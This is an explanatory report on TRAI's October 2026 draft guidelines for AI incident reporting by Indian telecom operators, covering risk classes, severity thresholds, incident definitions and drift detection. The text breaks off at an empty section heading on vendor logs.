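# Reporting serious AI incidents to India's telecom regulator: TRAI's draft of October 2026

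## The draft guidelines and the use of AI in Indian telecom networks

On 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), the statutory regulator of the country's telephone and internet operators, published draft guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in telecom networks and services. The draft would require operators to record and investigate every AI incident and report the serious ones to TRAI. An AI incident is roughly any event where the use or failure of an AI system causes, or could cause, harm or disruption.

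The text is a consultation draft and is not yet binding. TRAI asked for written comments by 27 November 2026, according to *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), the news agency IANS's account of the official statement. There is no date for a final decision, as EconoTimes noted on the day of publication in *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). Rai (2026) was still discussing the text as a draft on 24 November in *TRAI & AI*. TRAI sometimes extends its comment deadlines, as it did in May 2026 for two other consultations, one on public Wi-Fi and one on communication between vehicles and their surroundings.

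The Department of Telecommunications (DoT) and TRAI share responsibility for telecom in India. The DoT, part of the Ministry of Communications, licenses operators and makes the security rules for their networks. TRAI, a separate regulator, advises the government on licensing and policy, and also deals with tariffs, service quality and the handling of complaints. Its releases from the spring of 2026 include network quality tests in Punjab, monthly subscriber figures and a draft regulation on consumer complaints. TRAI first dealt with AI as an adviser, responding to a June 2019 letter from the DoT with recommendations on AI and big data (TRAI, 2023). In the 2026 draft, TRAI addresses operators directly, and they would send their incident reports to TRAI rather than to the DoT.

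### What AI does in a network and how it goes wrong

A mobile network has many thousands of radio sites, and their settings need adjusting as crowds gather, equipment ages and demand shifts through the day. Engineers and fixed rules used to do most of this work, but machine learning now does a growing share. In March 2026, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, listed self-optimising networks, predictive maintenance and spectrum management among the current uses of AI, according to The Hitavada's *AI becoming integral to how networks are designed, experienced* (2026).

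A mistake in traffic management can do the most damage in the least time. Kumar (2026) explains in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* that AI can predict a sudden rise in mobile data traffic in an area and help the operator allocate extra capacity there. Such a system typically forecasts the load on each site from past traffic and compares the forecast with the available capacity. It then either recommends new settings to an engineer or changes them itself, in which case a bad decision affects the network at once. In an invented case, the district outage, an AI traffic-management system makes a faulty configuration change, and mobile service fails across one district for five hours. The case involves no attacker and no personal data.

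Fault prediction models learn which patterns in alarms, temperatures and error counts came before past breakdowns, and they flag equipment that shows the same patterns. They may raise so many false alarms that repair crews stop trusting them, or they may miss a fault. A missed fault is hard to classify under any incident rule, because the AI failed to prevent the breakdown but did not cause it. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan, 2026) also mentions energy optimisation among the uses of AI in radio networks. These systems can put radio equipment to sleep when they expect little traffic, so a wrong forecast leaves people with weak coverage or none.

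Some failures are hard to recognise as AI failures. In beamforming, an antenna with many small elements steers a radio signal toward a particular phone by shifting the timing of the signal at each element, so that the waves add up in that direction. Machine learning can help to choose the beam by predicting where the phone will be a moment later. When the choice is poor, the user gets a slow connection or a dropped call, and probably blames the weather or the operator.

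Spam and fraud filters look for suspicious patterns in calls, messages and accounts. Jio and Airtel, two of the largest operators, already use AI for customer identification and fraud prevention, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. The operators' industry body, COAI (2026), has proposed that TRAI use its members' existing AI spam detection when it revises the rules on unwanted commercial calls. Lahoti spoke in February of AI that blocks hundreds of millions of spam calls a day, according to Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* (2026). At that scale, even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes. If a filter checked one billion legitimate calls a day and wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, it would mislabel 100,000 calls daily. People and businesses that are wrongly flagged can lose service.

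Customer service chatbots, though they look harmless by comparison, can misstate a tariff or turn away a valid complaint. A chatbot that gets one answer wrong will tend to give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

EconoTimes reports that TRAI lists biased results, shifts in model behaviour and deliberate attacks as dangers that could weaken the network. Bias is a systematic error that harms some people or places more than others. For example, a fraud filter trained mostly on city customers may flag migrant workers' calling habits too often. Model drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as the data a model receives come to differ from its training data. A new railway line, for instance, can make a forecast of network traffic less accurate. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs or training data to make it err. Spammers carry out a simple one when they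 reword a message until the filter lets it through.

The district outage could happen without any of the dangers on that list, because an unbiased, recently trained system that is not under attack can still make a bad configuration change. An incident rule that covered only those dangers would miss the outage, so it matters that the draft's recording duty covers all AI incidents.

### What operators would have to do

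According to EconoTimes, the draft covers licensed telecom service providers and entities authorised to establish, operate, maintain or expand networks, if they use or plan to use AI in their networks or services. Free Press Journal says it covers entities with licences under the Telegraph Act of 1885 or the Telecommunications Act of 2023, which replaced it. Operators with older licences would therefore be covered too. The draft would apply to the four big mobile operators, Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL. The wording about establishing and maintaining networks appears to also cover companies that run infrastructure without selling phone plans.

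Each operator would need an AI policy approved by its board or an equivalent body, and would have to review it at least once each financial year. The policy would cover risk assessment, approvals, data governance, human oversight and consumer grievances. Baburajan expects that operators might also keep inventories of their AI applications, though this is not a reported term of the draft. The reporting duty would hardly work without such inventories, because an operator that does not know where AI runs in its network cannot tell an AI incident from any other fault.

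The policy would also sort AI systems into three risk classes, high, medium and low. Operators would weigh a system's importance to the network and to the provision of services, its financial and operational outcomes, and its possible effects on consumers. Kumar suggests that a traffic-management system could be classed as high-risk because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile service in an area, while a chatbot for routine queries may fall lower. The operator assigns this class before any incident occurs. Each incident then receives a separate severity level (critical, high, moderate or low), and operators would report only critical and high incidents to TRAI. The two ratings need not match, because a high-risk system can have a minor fault and a low-risk chatbot could mislead many customers about how to keep their numbers working.

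A designated officer would have to approve an AI system before an operator uses it. EconoTimes also lists validation, conformity and impact assessments, which operators would carry out before deploying or modifying a system. Operators retrain some models often to counter drift. If each retraining counted as a modification and required new assessments, operators would have a reason to retrain less.

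Press accounts of the draft differ in emphasis on human oversight. Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त*, a Hindi version of a report by the news agency PTI, says TRAI stresses human supervision of all AI systems. Free Press Journal refers to "appropriate" supervision. Nobody can check hundreds of millions of blocked calls one by one, so oversight of a spam filter can only mean what Kumar describes, with employees monitoring the system and stepping in when it makes a wrong decision. A traffic-management system makes fewer, more consequential changes, so an engineer could in principle approve each one, though this would be somewhat slower.

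Operators would remain accountable for the outcomes of the AI they use, whether they build it, buy it or do both. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) describes them as directly answerable for whatever goes wrong, including in vendors' systems. Writers on AI regulation call the party that develops or supplies a system the provider and the party that uses it the deployer. In telecom the provider is often an equipment maker, such as Nokia or Ericsson, which are both building AI into their network products. Nokia has also introduced a platform with the chip company NVIDIA on which operators can build AI agents for network operations. The draft places the duty on the deployer, which is sensible because the operator holds the licence and sees the outage. But the operator may not know why the model did what it did. If the faulty change in the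 district outage came from a vendor's model, the operator would have to give TRAI an explanation that only the vendor could fully supply, so its contract with the vendor would have to give it access to the evidence.

Incident reporting depends on this groundwork. By the time of the district outage, the operator should already have a risk class for the system, a record of who approved it and the results of earlier tests. A senior executive would head an internal committee on AI governance and safety, and central databases would store incidents and reports of harm to users. TRAI has published no estimate of compliance costs with the draft, according to EconoTimes.

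### Where the proposal came from

In July 2023, TRAI recommended a regulatory framework for AI in all sectors, not only telecom, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. It also recommended an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, to oversee responsible development. Legal 500, a guide to law firms, has a summary of these recommendations. TRAI's chairman later told reporters that the recommendations were with the government, Lokmat Times reported.

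The government chose a lighter approach. On 5 November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued the India AI Governance Guidelines, a set of principles, recommendations and practical guidance for every sector. According to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary, a sub-committee set up in 2023 wrote a first draft, and the ministry received more than 2,500 submissions on it in 2025. The guidelines were formally released in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. PIB, the government's press office, describes the approach as principle-based, with seven guiding "sutras" and new institutions that include an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute. Under the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the institute's work is research, draft standards and safety testing. The new bodies do not include the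 statutory authority that TRAI had proposed. TRAI now offers something narrower. According to IANS, it decided to frame its own guidelines so that the telecom sector would apply the national ones consistently.

The idea of a separate reporting channel for AI incidents also came up in that national process. The sub-committee's report used a very broad notion of an AI incident, which included malfunctions, discriminatory results, system failures, privacy violations and unforeseeable consequences. Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, a commentary on the report, called it a key shortcoming that the sub-committee wanted to regulate such incidents separately, on the assumption that they go beyond ordinary cyber incidents. The objection has some force when somebody attacks a model, because that is already a cyber incident and a second channel would require a second report. It is weaker for malfunctions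 such as the district outage, which involves no intrusion or stolen data and fits badly under a rule designed for security breaches.

In January 2026, Lahoti raised concerns about how AI-based systems function and what they could do to millions of users, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI reshaping telecom operations, raises transparency and accountability concerns*. He made his fullest statement on 14 September at a COAI event, where he said that operators must prepare for automated decisions that go wrong, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). He asked whether staff could quickly override an incorrect decision, and whether service could continue when a function that depends on AI became unavailable. He also warned that automated systems might wrongly mark a legitimate customer or business as harmful, and called for thresholds and review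 mechanisms to guard against this.

He did not want excessive prescription, but nor did he want to leave new technology outside the rules until problems surfaced. He favoured a focus on "outcomes and risks". Much of the October draft was already in that speech, including risk assessments, testing before deployment and human oversight. In The Pioneer's account, he also asked operators to keep logs of AI decisions but did not mention sending incident reports to the regulator, a demand that came with the draft six weeks later.

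## Which AI failures would count as serious

Operators would assign each AI incident one of four severity levels. They would have to report only critical and high incidents to TRAI, which has not yet defined the criteria for any level, according to Free Press Journal. Jagran's Hindi report calls the top two levels "extremely serious" and "serious", and also gives no criteria.

The line between high and moderate matters most, because operators report incidents above it to TRAI and keep those below it to themselves. Operators report both critical and high incidents, so the line between those two levels would matter only if TRAI set a shorter deadline or asked for more detail for critical ones. Without criteria for either line, one operator could rate a fault high while another rated the same fault moderate, and TRAI would learn of only the first. The stricter operator would then look less reliable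 because it had reported the fault.

Press accounts quote no definition of an AI incident from the draft either. Operators would need one before rating severity, since the duty to record incidents applies at every severity level. The draft's title, as listed by TRAI (2026), refers to both telecom networks and the provision of telecom services, so failures in customer service could count as well as failures in the radio network. Kumar reports TRAI's view that malfunctioning AI systems could disrupt services, affect consumers and threaten critical infrastructure. This description doesn't specify how severe the harm must be, so a disruption could be anything from one dropped call to a network failure across a whole state.

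TRAI could not simply adopt a national scale. CeRAI's *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, from a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, recommends that the country develop standard definitions of AI incidents, risks and harms, and classifications that consider type, severity, scope, source and pathway separately. Severity is how badly the harm affects each person, and scope is how widely it spreads. The draft's single four-step scale would have to combine these two, and it is far from obvious how a small harm to a million people should rank against a grave harm to ten.

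### A system's risk class and an incident's severity

The draft does name factors for an AI system's risk class, but that class is a poor measure of how serious an incident is. An operator with no severity criteria might use it anyway, reporting every incident in a high-risk system and none in a low-risk one. It would then report minor incidents and miss serious ones.

Suppose a high-risk traffic-management system reduces capacity at one rural site at three in the morning, a dozen phones lose their connection, and an engineer restores the setting ten minutes later. Now suppose a chatbot in the lowest risk class tells prepaid customers for two weeks that they can ignore a notice to verify their identity, and 50,000 of them lose their numbers. Under the shortcut, TRAI would receive a report of the first incident but not the second. The risk class reflects what the operator expected of a system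 before anything went wrong, and the chatbot incident would be good evidence that the operator had underestimated the risk. A sensible rule would require the operator to reconsider the class at once, without waiting for the yearly policy review.

The risk class is more useful for near misses. Suppose the traffic-management system proposes the change that would black out the district, and an engineer cancels it in time. Nobody loses service, so the incident is trivial in terms of actual harm, but its possible harm may make it one of the most valuable reports TRAI could get, because the same model may be running in other districts with less attentive engineers. TRAI's chairman also cautioned in his September speech that greater intelligence in networks must not create new single points of failure, according to The Pioneer. To find such points early, a regulator would have to count possible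 harm in some form. It is unclear from press accounts whether the draft would base severity on actual harm, possible harm or a mixture.

### A definition written for telecom

Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose a definition specific to telecom in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, published in the 2026 volume of *Computer Law & Security Review*. Avinash Agarwal works for the DoT, and Manisha Nene works at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, under the Ministry of Defence. They state that their views are personal, so the definition is not DoT policy.

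The draft would count any "event, circumstance, or malfunction" as serious if it involves the deployment or operation of AI in telecom networks or services and leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results. It would count whether or not anyone intended it.

The first result is the disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions. The district outage qualifies, and so does a network that only slows down, because degradation is enough.

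The second is unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse. This category largely overlaps with ordinary security rules.

The third is the introduction of bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes into automated processes. This part of the definition concerns the condition of the system rather than harm. An operator that deployed a model with skewed training data would have an incident on the first day, before any customer noticed. The phrase "unpredictable outcomes" is also very broad. Forecasting models are wrong to some degree every day, so a literal reading could make routine errors count as incidents.

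The fourth is harm to individuals, property or the environment, which would include injury to someone who could not call an ambulance during an outage.

The words "directly or indirectly" help cover failures in fault prediction, where a model misses a failing part but does not cause the breakdown. Agarwal and Nene evidently mean to include such failures, since they list overlooked hardware faults among their examples. The definition is less clear about near misses. If an AI system proposes a bad change and an engineer cancels it, there is no disruption, so the case would count only if the proposal itself were an unpredictable outcome.

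The article's introduction gives a shorter version of the definition, which covers only critical telecom infrastructure and omits bias. Under that version, failures of most customer service chatbots would probably not count, and a biased model would count only once it had degraded service or harmed someone. If TRAI started from the article, it would have to choose between the two versions.

Agarwal and Nene build on the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms covered are injury to people's health, disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal protections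 for fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

The district outage meets the OECD test if a mobile network is critical infrastructure. It is less clear whether a model that gives some villages slower data does. That might count as harm to a community, or as a rights violation if the law forbids that kind of unequal treatment. The telecom definition clearly includes it.

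Agarwal and Nene object that the OECD and EU definitions both set high thresholds and concentrate on severe, tangible outcomes. The objection fits the EU's AI Act well, because the Act refers to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It fits the OECD definition less well, because that definition sets no minimum size for a disruption. The OECD definition's main gap for telecom is that it doesn't clearly cover poor service and bias.

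### Operational failures, attacks and data breaches

The article sorts 22 examples into three groups, and more than half of them are operational failures that involve neither a security breach nor a data protection violation. For example, an AI system might schedule reboots at peak hours, send repair crews to the wrong places first during an outage, or give customers different service according to their handset brand. The list also includes AI-made configuration errors that lower service quality without affecting security or personal data, and the district outage is a severe case of this.

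The cybersecurity group includes inputs designed to evade an AI intrusion detector, and tampering with tools that detect unusual activity to let an attacker move through the network unseen. The data protection group includes cases where a model infers a customer's location or habits without a lawful basis, or a chatbot discloses private information.

Some examples do not fit well in their groups. An AI firewall that wrongly blocks legitimate traffic is listed under cybersecurity, though it may involve no attacker and resembles a spam filter's mistake. The same group includes phishing messages that criminals write with generative AI and send to telecom staff. The criminals' model does not run in the operator's network, so the article's own definition probably does not cover this case. TRAI would have to say whether an attacker's use of AI makes an ordinary attack an AI incident. If it does,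 the category could soon include most phishing.

The groups also don't indicate how severe an incident is. Suppose an intruder had manipulated the traffic-management system into making the faulty change. The outage would move from the operational group to the cybersecurity group, but customers would still have no service for five hours. The cause affects who should investigate and which other laws apply, but it is a poor guide to how much harm people suffered.

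Ordinary software can also misconfigure a network, and Agarwal and Nene accept that bias and poor performance occur without AI. They argue that AI differs in scale, opacity and autonomy: a small flaw can spread faster than people can react, engineers may be unable to tell why a model made a decision, and a model that keeps learning can develop faults that the original design didn't have. This argument doesn't help much in rating the district outage, because a faulty script could black out the district just as fast and leave its customers no better off. The argument is stronger for slow failures, because a system that adapts by itself can come to behave differently from the version the operator tested without anyone changing it on purpose.

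The examples are plausible, but the article does not present them as real incidents. Agarwal and Nene write that operators are reluctant to disclose such failures for commercial and reputational reasons. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend on open submissions, mostly cover consumer-facing harms, and tend to omit details such as root causes and severity levels. TRAI therefore has little past data for estimating how many incidents a given threshold would catch.

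The draft's account of the dangers is close to that in Agarwal and Nene's article. The article and EconoTimes's account of the draft both list biased algorithms, unintended model behaviour such as drift, and adversarial attacks, in that order. Both also describe a threat to the resilience of telecom infrastructure, "particularly in its critical components" in the article and "especially in critical components" in EconoTimes. Agarwal and Nene also suggest that either TRAI or the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the DoT's technical arm, could manage AI incidents.

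The resemblance does not show that TRAI used the article, because bias, drift and attacks are standard items in writing about AI risk, and EconoTimes paraphrases the draft. The article and the draft also differ. The article suggests four risk levels for AI systems (low, limited, high and unacceptable), while the draft has three. The article also recommends mandatory reports of "high-risk incidents", which confuses the rating of a system with the rating of an event. The draft is clearer on this point because it keeps the two ratings separate.

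### Three failures under different thresholds

A severity rule needs to use facts that an operator can establish. Three invented cases, with assumed figures, show which facts matter and how easily the choice of threshold changes whether a failure counts as serious.

| | District outage | Beamforming model | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers experience | No mobile service | Data speeds 40 per cent lower | Missing messages from their bank |
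| Customers affected | 400,000 | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Duration | Five hours | Six months | Three hours |
| Area | One district | Outskirts of several towns | Nationwide |
| Emergency calls | Fail where no other network is in range | A few fail where the signal is weakest | Unaffected |
| Reversibility | Engineers restore the old settings | Engineers retrain the model | Engineers undo the update, but one-time passwords have expired |

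If TRAI required a report whenever 100,000 customers lost service for an hour, the district outage would easily qualify. It would not qualify if the threshold were one million customers, even though the operator's network had failed across a whole district. A smaller operator with 60,000 customers there could have the same fault and fall below both thresholds. A rule based on the share of local customers who lose service would treat the two operators alike. It would also cover outages in thinly populated districts, where people may have no other network.

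Emergency calls complicate the rating further. A phone can usually place an emergency call over another operator's network if one is in range, so the same outage might leave emergency services reachable in the district's main town but not in a valley that no other operator serves. If TRAI treated any loss of emergency calling as critical, the operator would need to know about its rivals' coverage before it could rate its own outage.

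Reversibility is a poor test of how serious an outage is. Fully restoring the network does not undo the five-hour outage or a failed call for an ambulance. A rule based only on whether the system had recovered would rate almost every outage as minor.

A beamforming model can fail if it is trained on skewed data. Agarwal and Nene take this example from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that promotes open radio networks. Engineers collect data in a square test area, but most of it comes from users along one diagonal path. The model appears to work perfectly because they test it on data with the same skew. Once it is in service, people away from the diagonal get a weaker connection, and the operator's standard tests don't detect the problem.

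In a real network, the skew may follow past investment. Agarwal and Nene cite a warning from Ericsson that such investment has given some areas better infrastructure and different usage data. A model that learns from those data may run the network well only in those areas, often to the disadvantage of rural or poorer users. A count of affected customers would miss this pattern, so a severity rule meant to address fairness would also have to depend on who those customers are.

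Nobody loses service altogether in the beamforming failure, so a rule about outages would not cover it. A rule about degraded service would need a minimum drop in quality, a minimum duration and a fair comparison, such as similar areas that the model serves well. Suppose TRAI asked for reports when at least 10,000 customers had clearly worse service for 30 days. The failure would qualify if the 30 days were counted from when the operator switched the model on. If they were counted from when the operator discovered the problem, and engineers fixed the model within two weeks, it would not qualify.

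Whether a failure reaches the 10,000-customer threshold depends just as much on how the operator counts incidents. If the 30,000 customers are spread over 60 radio sites, an operator that logged a separate incident for every site would record about 500 customers in each, while one that treated the model as the source of a single incident would record all 30,000. The OECD's phrase "series of events" supports the single count, as does the word "circumstance", which appears in both definitions and suits a failure with no clear beginning.

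Separate tests for lost service and poor service would probably give more sensible results than a single formula that multiplies customers by hours. Under that formula, the district outage comes to two million customer-hours. The beamforming failure comes to zero if only lost service counts, and to about 130 million over 180 days if degraded service counts in full. Even if each degraded hour counts for only 40 per cent, to reflect the loss of speed, the total is about 52 million, or 26 times that of the outage. Few people would accept that ranking, because although months of slow data is a real harm, the customers affected can still phone a doctor.

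Agarwal and Nene mention that an AI spam filter such as Bharti Airtel's could block legitimate communications, which they describe as a problem of fairness and service quality with no security breach. In an invented example, an update makes a filter treat a bank's messages as spam. For three hours, 200,000 customers do not receive their one-time passwords, and some cannot make payments.

The operator could count blocked messages, but filters make mistakes on ordinary days too. If a filter wrongly blocks 100,000 messages on a normal day, a threshold of 100,000 would flag every normal day as well as the bank incident, while a threshold of one million would flag neither. The operator would have to measure the rise above the filter's usual error rate, which it would need to know beforehand.

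The content of the messages also matters. A few hundred blocked warnings from a hospital may do more damage than 200,000 blocked payment reminders. An operator may recognise the sender without knowing what depended on the message, so complaints from users and businesses would be important evidence of how severe such an incident was.

The harm also depends on what happens after the filter flags a sender. In February 2026 TRAI directed operators to share their AI spam data within hours and to act against suspected spammers even when no customer had complained. Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI directs telcos to share AI-based spam data on DLT platform* (2026) reports that the operators at both ends of a call must coordinate their action, although TRAI did not explicitly require them to block suspected numbers. One operator could therefore act on a mistake made by another operator's filter. Unless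 TRAI specifies whose incident it is, each operator might count only the part it sees and rate it as minor.

In March TRAI proposed a stronger penalty for spam, under which a violator could lose all its connections, including those it had not misused, according to PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts* (2026). A small business that a filter had wrongly flagged could lose every phone line at once. Operators have warned that restoring a wrongly blocked user can require a fresh identity check. A false flag that once led to a few unanswered calls would then leave the sender without service for days, even if the filter was as accurate as before. TRAI would need to revisit its severity criteria whenever another rule changed the consequences of a flag.

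### A broad trigger or a narrow one

Agarwal and Nene's main argument for a broad approach is that high thresholds exclude slow harms, such as service that worsens as a model drifts, unequal quality caused by bias, and inefficient network management that causes widespread but non-critical problems. They argue that somebody should track these failures systematically because they wear down trust and resilience over time. The beamforming case supports their argument. No single day in those six months would have looked like an emergency, so a rule built around emergencies would not have covered any of that period.

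However, requiring operators to report every small fault could produce more reports than TRAI can handle. Baburajan notes that wrong AI recommendations or automated changes could affect service quality, network availability or security, and service quality in particular varies all the time. If an operator ran 50 AI systems and each had two recordable faults a week, it would record 5,200 incidents a year, and four operators of that size would record nearly 21,000. If all of them went to TRAI, its staff could easily overlook the few dozen that deserved attention, while the operators' engineers spent their time filling in forms. Agarwal and Nene themselves list limited capacity to process incidents among the barriers to reporting, along with redundant data and a sense that reporting is futile.

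The draft handles the volume of incidents reasonably by asking operators to record everything but report only the top two levels. Agarwal and Nene similarly recommend a wide definition, with mandatory reporting only for the more dangerous incidents. Minor faults would then stay in the operators' own databases and not go to TRAI.

Under this arrangement, the severity criteria determine whether slow harms are reported to TRAI. If poor service can never rank above moderate, the beamforming failure will stay in the operator's database however long it lasts. TRAI could prevent that by raising an incident's severity level after a set time or a set number of recurrences. It could also ask for periodic totals of moderate and low incidents, which would show a rising trend without a full report on each fault. Press accounts mention neither measure.

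There is also a case for starting with a fairly low threshold and raising it later. TRAI will find out within months if the threshold is too low, because it will receive more reports than it can use. But if very few reports arrive because the threshold is too high, TRAI could not easily tell whether the networks are working well or the rule is missing their failures.

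## From detecting a failure to notifying TRAI

Press accounts only outline the procedure operators would follow. Operators' AI policies would have to cover incident management, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026). Much of the procedure could therefore depend on what each operator's board approves.

CeRAI lists six stages for India: identification, reporting, assessment, publication and notification, response, and resolution. An operator could hardly follow that order in an emergency such as a district-wide outage, when its engineers must respond before they assess anything.

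Suppose in the district outage the AI system makes its faulty change at 2 pm and engineers restore service at 7 pm. At 10 the next morning they establish that the AI system was responsible, and at 4 that afternoon a manager rates the incident critical. A gap like this between the failure and its explanation is quite likely, and it makes the deadline hard to set.

### Detection and the first record

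The operator would notice the outage within minutes, because hundreds of radio sites would raise alarms. But the alarms would show only that the sites had failed, so engineers would probably suspect a cut cable or a power failure first. Even an employee assigned to watch the traffic-management system might see nothing odd, because the system would have issued a command and the network would have carried it out.

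An operator that never looks for an AI cause will record few AI incidents. One inexpensive remedy is to automatically compare every outage with recent changes made by AI systems, and to open a provisional entry in the incident database whenever such a change came shortly before the fault. Many of these matches would turn out to be coincidences, and the operator could close those entries within a day. The comparison requires a reliable log of AI decisions, which TRAI's chairman asked operators to keep when he spoke in September.

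It would work less well when two systems cause a fault together. TRAI warned of risks from poor supervision of "autonomous learning and systemic interactions", according to Business Standard. For example, an energy-saving model might put a radio site to sleep because it predicts little traffic overnight, while a traffic model with an outdated list of active sites steers phones toward it. Each system's log would show a normal decision, so an engineer would have to compare the two logs to find the fault, and might have no reason to do so.

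According to EconoTimes, the draft calls for one central database of AI incidents and another for reports of harm to telecom users and their resolution. Jagran describes a single database for both. Free Press Journal refers to databases in the plural and adds that they must support investigation, mitigation and resolution, so they would need to hold more than a list of faults. In all three accounts, each operator appears to keep its own records. If two operators bought the same faulty model and both rated the resulting incidents moderate, each would record its own incident and nobody would connect the two.

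### When drift becomes an incident

Model drift has no exact start time, unlike the district outage, which began at 2 pm. The main technical guidance on detecting drift in telecom networks is Recommendation Q.4081 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecom. The ITU approved it in January 2026 and published it in March, according to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*.

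The recommendation treats monitoring as the continuous, real-time observation of an AI system in service. According to the official summary, ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning/artificial intelligence in future networks* (2026), operators should define parameters and events to monitor, and use the results to decide whether a model needs an update. CADE lists four things to monitor: the input data, the model's performance, its use of resources such as computing power, and drift. In the recommended framework, one layer collects data from the network, a second analyses them, and a third presents the results, which are then used to improve the system.

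The ITU distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift usually means a change in the inputs, and concept drift usually means a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. If a road opens and a model starts receiving data from many more fast-moving phones, that is data drift. If a new tower block weakens the signal behind it, the same reading from the same phone may now require a different decision, which is concept drift.

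Q.4081 is non-binding guidance, and it lets the monitoring strategy depend on the use case, the data and business requirements. That flexibility is reasonable for engineering, but two operators could both follow the recommendation and give dates weeks apart for the same failure.

An invented example shows how far apart the dates can be. When a caller drives across a town, the network hands the call over from one radio site to the next, and an AI model chooses when. On Monday 4 January 2027, a bypass opens outside the town. The model learned mostly from slow town traffic, so it hands over calls from fast cars too late and some of them drop. As more drivers take the bypass, the share of dropped calls in the area rises from its usual 1.0 per cent to 1.6 per cent in the sixth week. Every Monday, the operator calculates its figures for the previous week.

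| Week ending | Dropped calls | Running total of the rise above 1.0% (percentage points) | Share of calls from fast-moving phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 1.1% | 0.1 | 16% |
| 17 January | 1.2% | 0.3 | 19% |
| 24 January | 1.3% | 0.6 | 22% |
| 31 January | 1.4% | 1.0 | 24% |
| 7 February | 1.5% | 1.5 | 26% |
| 14 February | 1.6% | 2.1 | 27% |

Suppose first that the operator uses a fixed limit and raises an alarm when the weekly rate exceeds 1.5 per cent. It would discover the problem on 15 February. A fixed limit is easy to explain and audit, but it doesn't detect a slow rise until the rise is large. If the rate had settled at 1.4 per cent, the operator would never have raised an alarm.

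A running total catches slow changes sooner. The operator adds up each week's rise above the usual 1.0 per cent, subtracts any fall below it, and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.5 percentage points. This rule raises the alarm on 25 January. A single week at 1.4 per cent would not trigger it, but several mildly bad weeks in a row would.

The operator could also monitor the model's inputs. If fast-moving phones made 10 per cent of the calls in the training data, and the operator set an alarm at 15 per cent, it would get a warning on 11 January. It would then know that conditions had changed, but not whether the change had done harm, because a dropped-call rate of 1.1 per cent could be ordinary variation. The alarm would also miss concept drift, in which the inputs can look the same as before.

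The earliest and latest dates are five weeks apart. If the area carries one million calls a week, each tenth of a percentage point added to the dropped-call rate means 1,000 more dropped calls a week. The model would have caused 1,000 extra dropped calls by 11 January, 6,000 by 25 January and 21,000 by 15 February. Engineers might later trace the failure to the opening of the bypass and date it to 4 January, although the model did not change that day.

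TRAI could let the detection rule vary by system and require operators to write down the rule for each high-risk system before deployment, so that nobody could pick a convenient one afterwards. The database could then hold both the date of the alarm and the estimated start of the failure. India's central bank already separates the two in its sample AI incident form (RBI, 2025), which has different fields for the time of an incident and the time of its detection.

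### What complaints can reveal

The second database could matter most for failures that look like successes in the operator's own figures. Suppose an update causes a fraud filter to flag people who top up their prepaid accounts from another state, and it begins to suspend migrant workers' numbers. The radio sites would still be working normally, and the filter's weekly summary would show an increase in suspected fraudsters caught.

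Customers would notice the fault first. If the operator usually receives 20 complaints a week about wrongly suspended numbers and then receives 65, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, because random variation around an average of 20 is typically four or five complaints in either direction. If 50 of the 65 customers had topped up from another state, that pattern would also suggest the cause. An analyst could compare the dates with the log of software updates and open an entry in the incident database.

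Smaller rises are harder to interpret. An operator that tracked 50 types of complaint and investigated every one that rose two standard deviations above its average would get roughly one false alarm a week. A large operator could handle that, but tracking each type separately in every district would multiply the false alarms, and the operator would then need a stricter test.

More fundamentally, customers rarely know that AI has harmed them. A migrant worker whose number was blocked by the fraud filter will tell the call centre that his phone has stopped working, and the agent may log a SIM fault. If the harm database holds only complaints already recognised as AI-related, it will miss the cases where it would be most useful. The operator would do better to compare all complaints with its AI systems' decisions and copy a complaint into the database when, for example, the fraud filter had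 acted on the same number in the previous few days.

The complaint channel can also fail. A customer whose number the filter has suspended may be unable to phone the helpline, and if a chatbot wrongly turns complaints away, the database will have no record of those mistakes. TelecomTalk reports that TRAI has proposed online satisfaction surveys after operators close a complaint or an appeal. These could fill part of the gap by letting customers report that their phone still doesn't work after the operator has marked their complaint as resolved. The surveys would not reach people who never managed to complain.

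Press accounts don't make clear whether the draft would link the two databases. Keeping them separate makes sense because complaints contain personal details that network engineers seldom need. But a shared reference number would be enough to connect 50 complaints to one incident. The operator could then raise the incident's severity level as complaints arrived, and check before closing the incident whether the affected customers had got their numbers back.

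### Investigation and the vendor's logs

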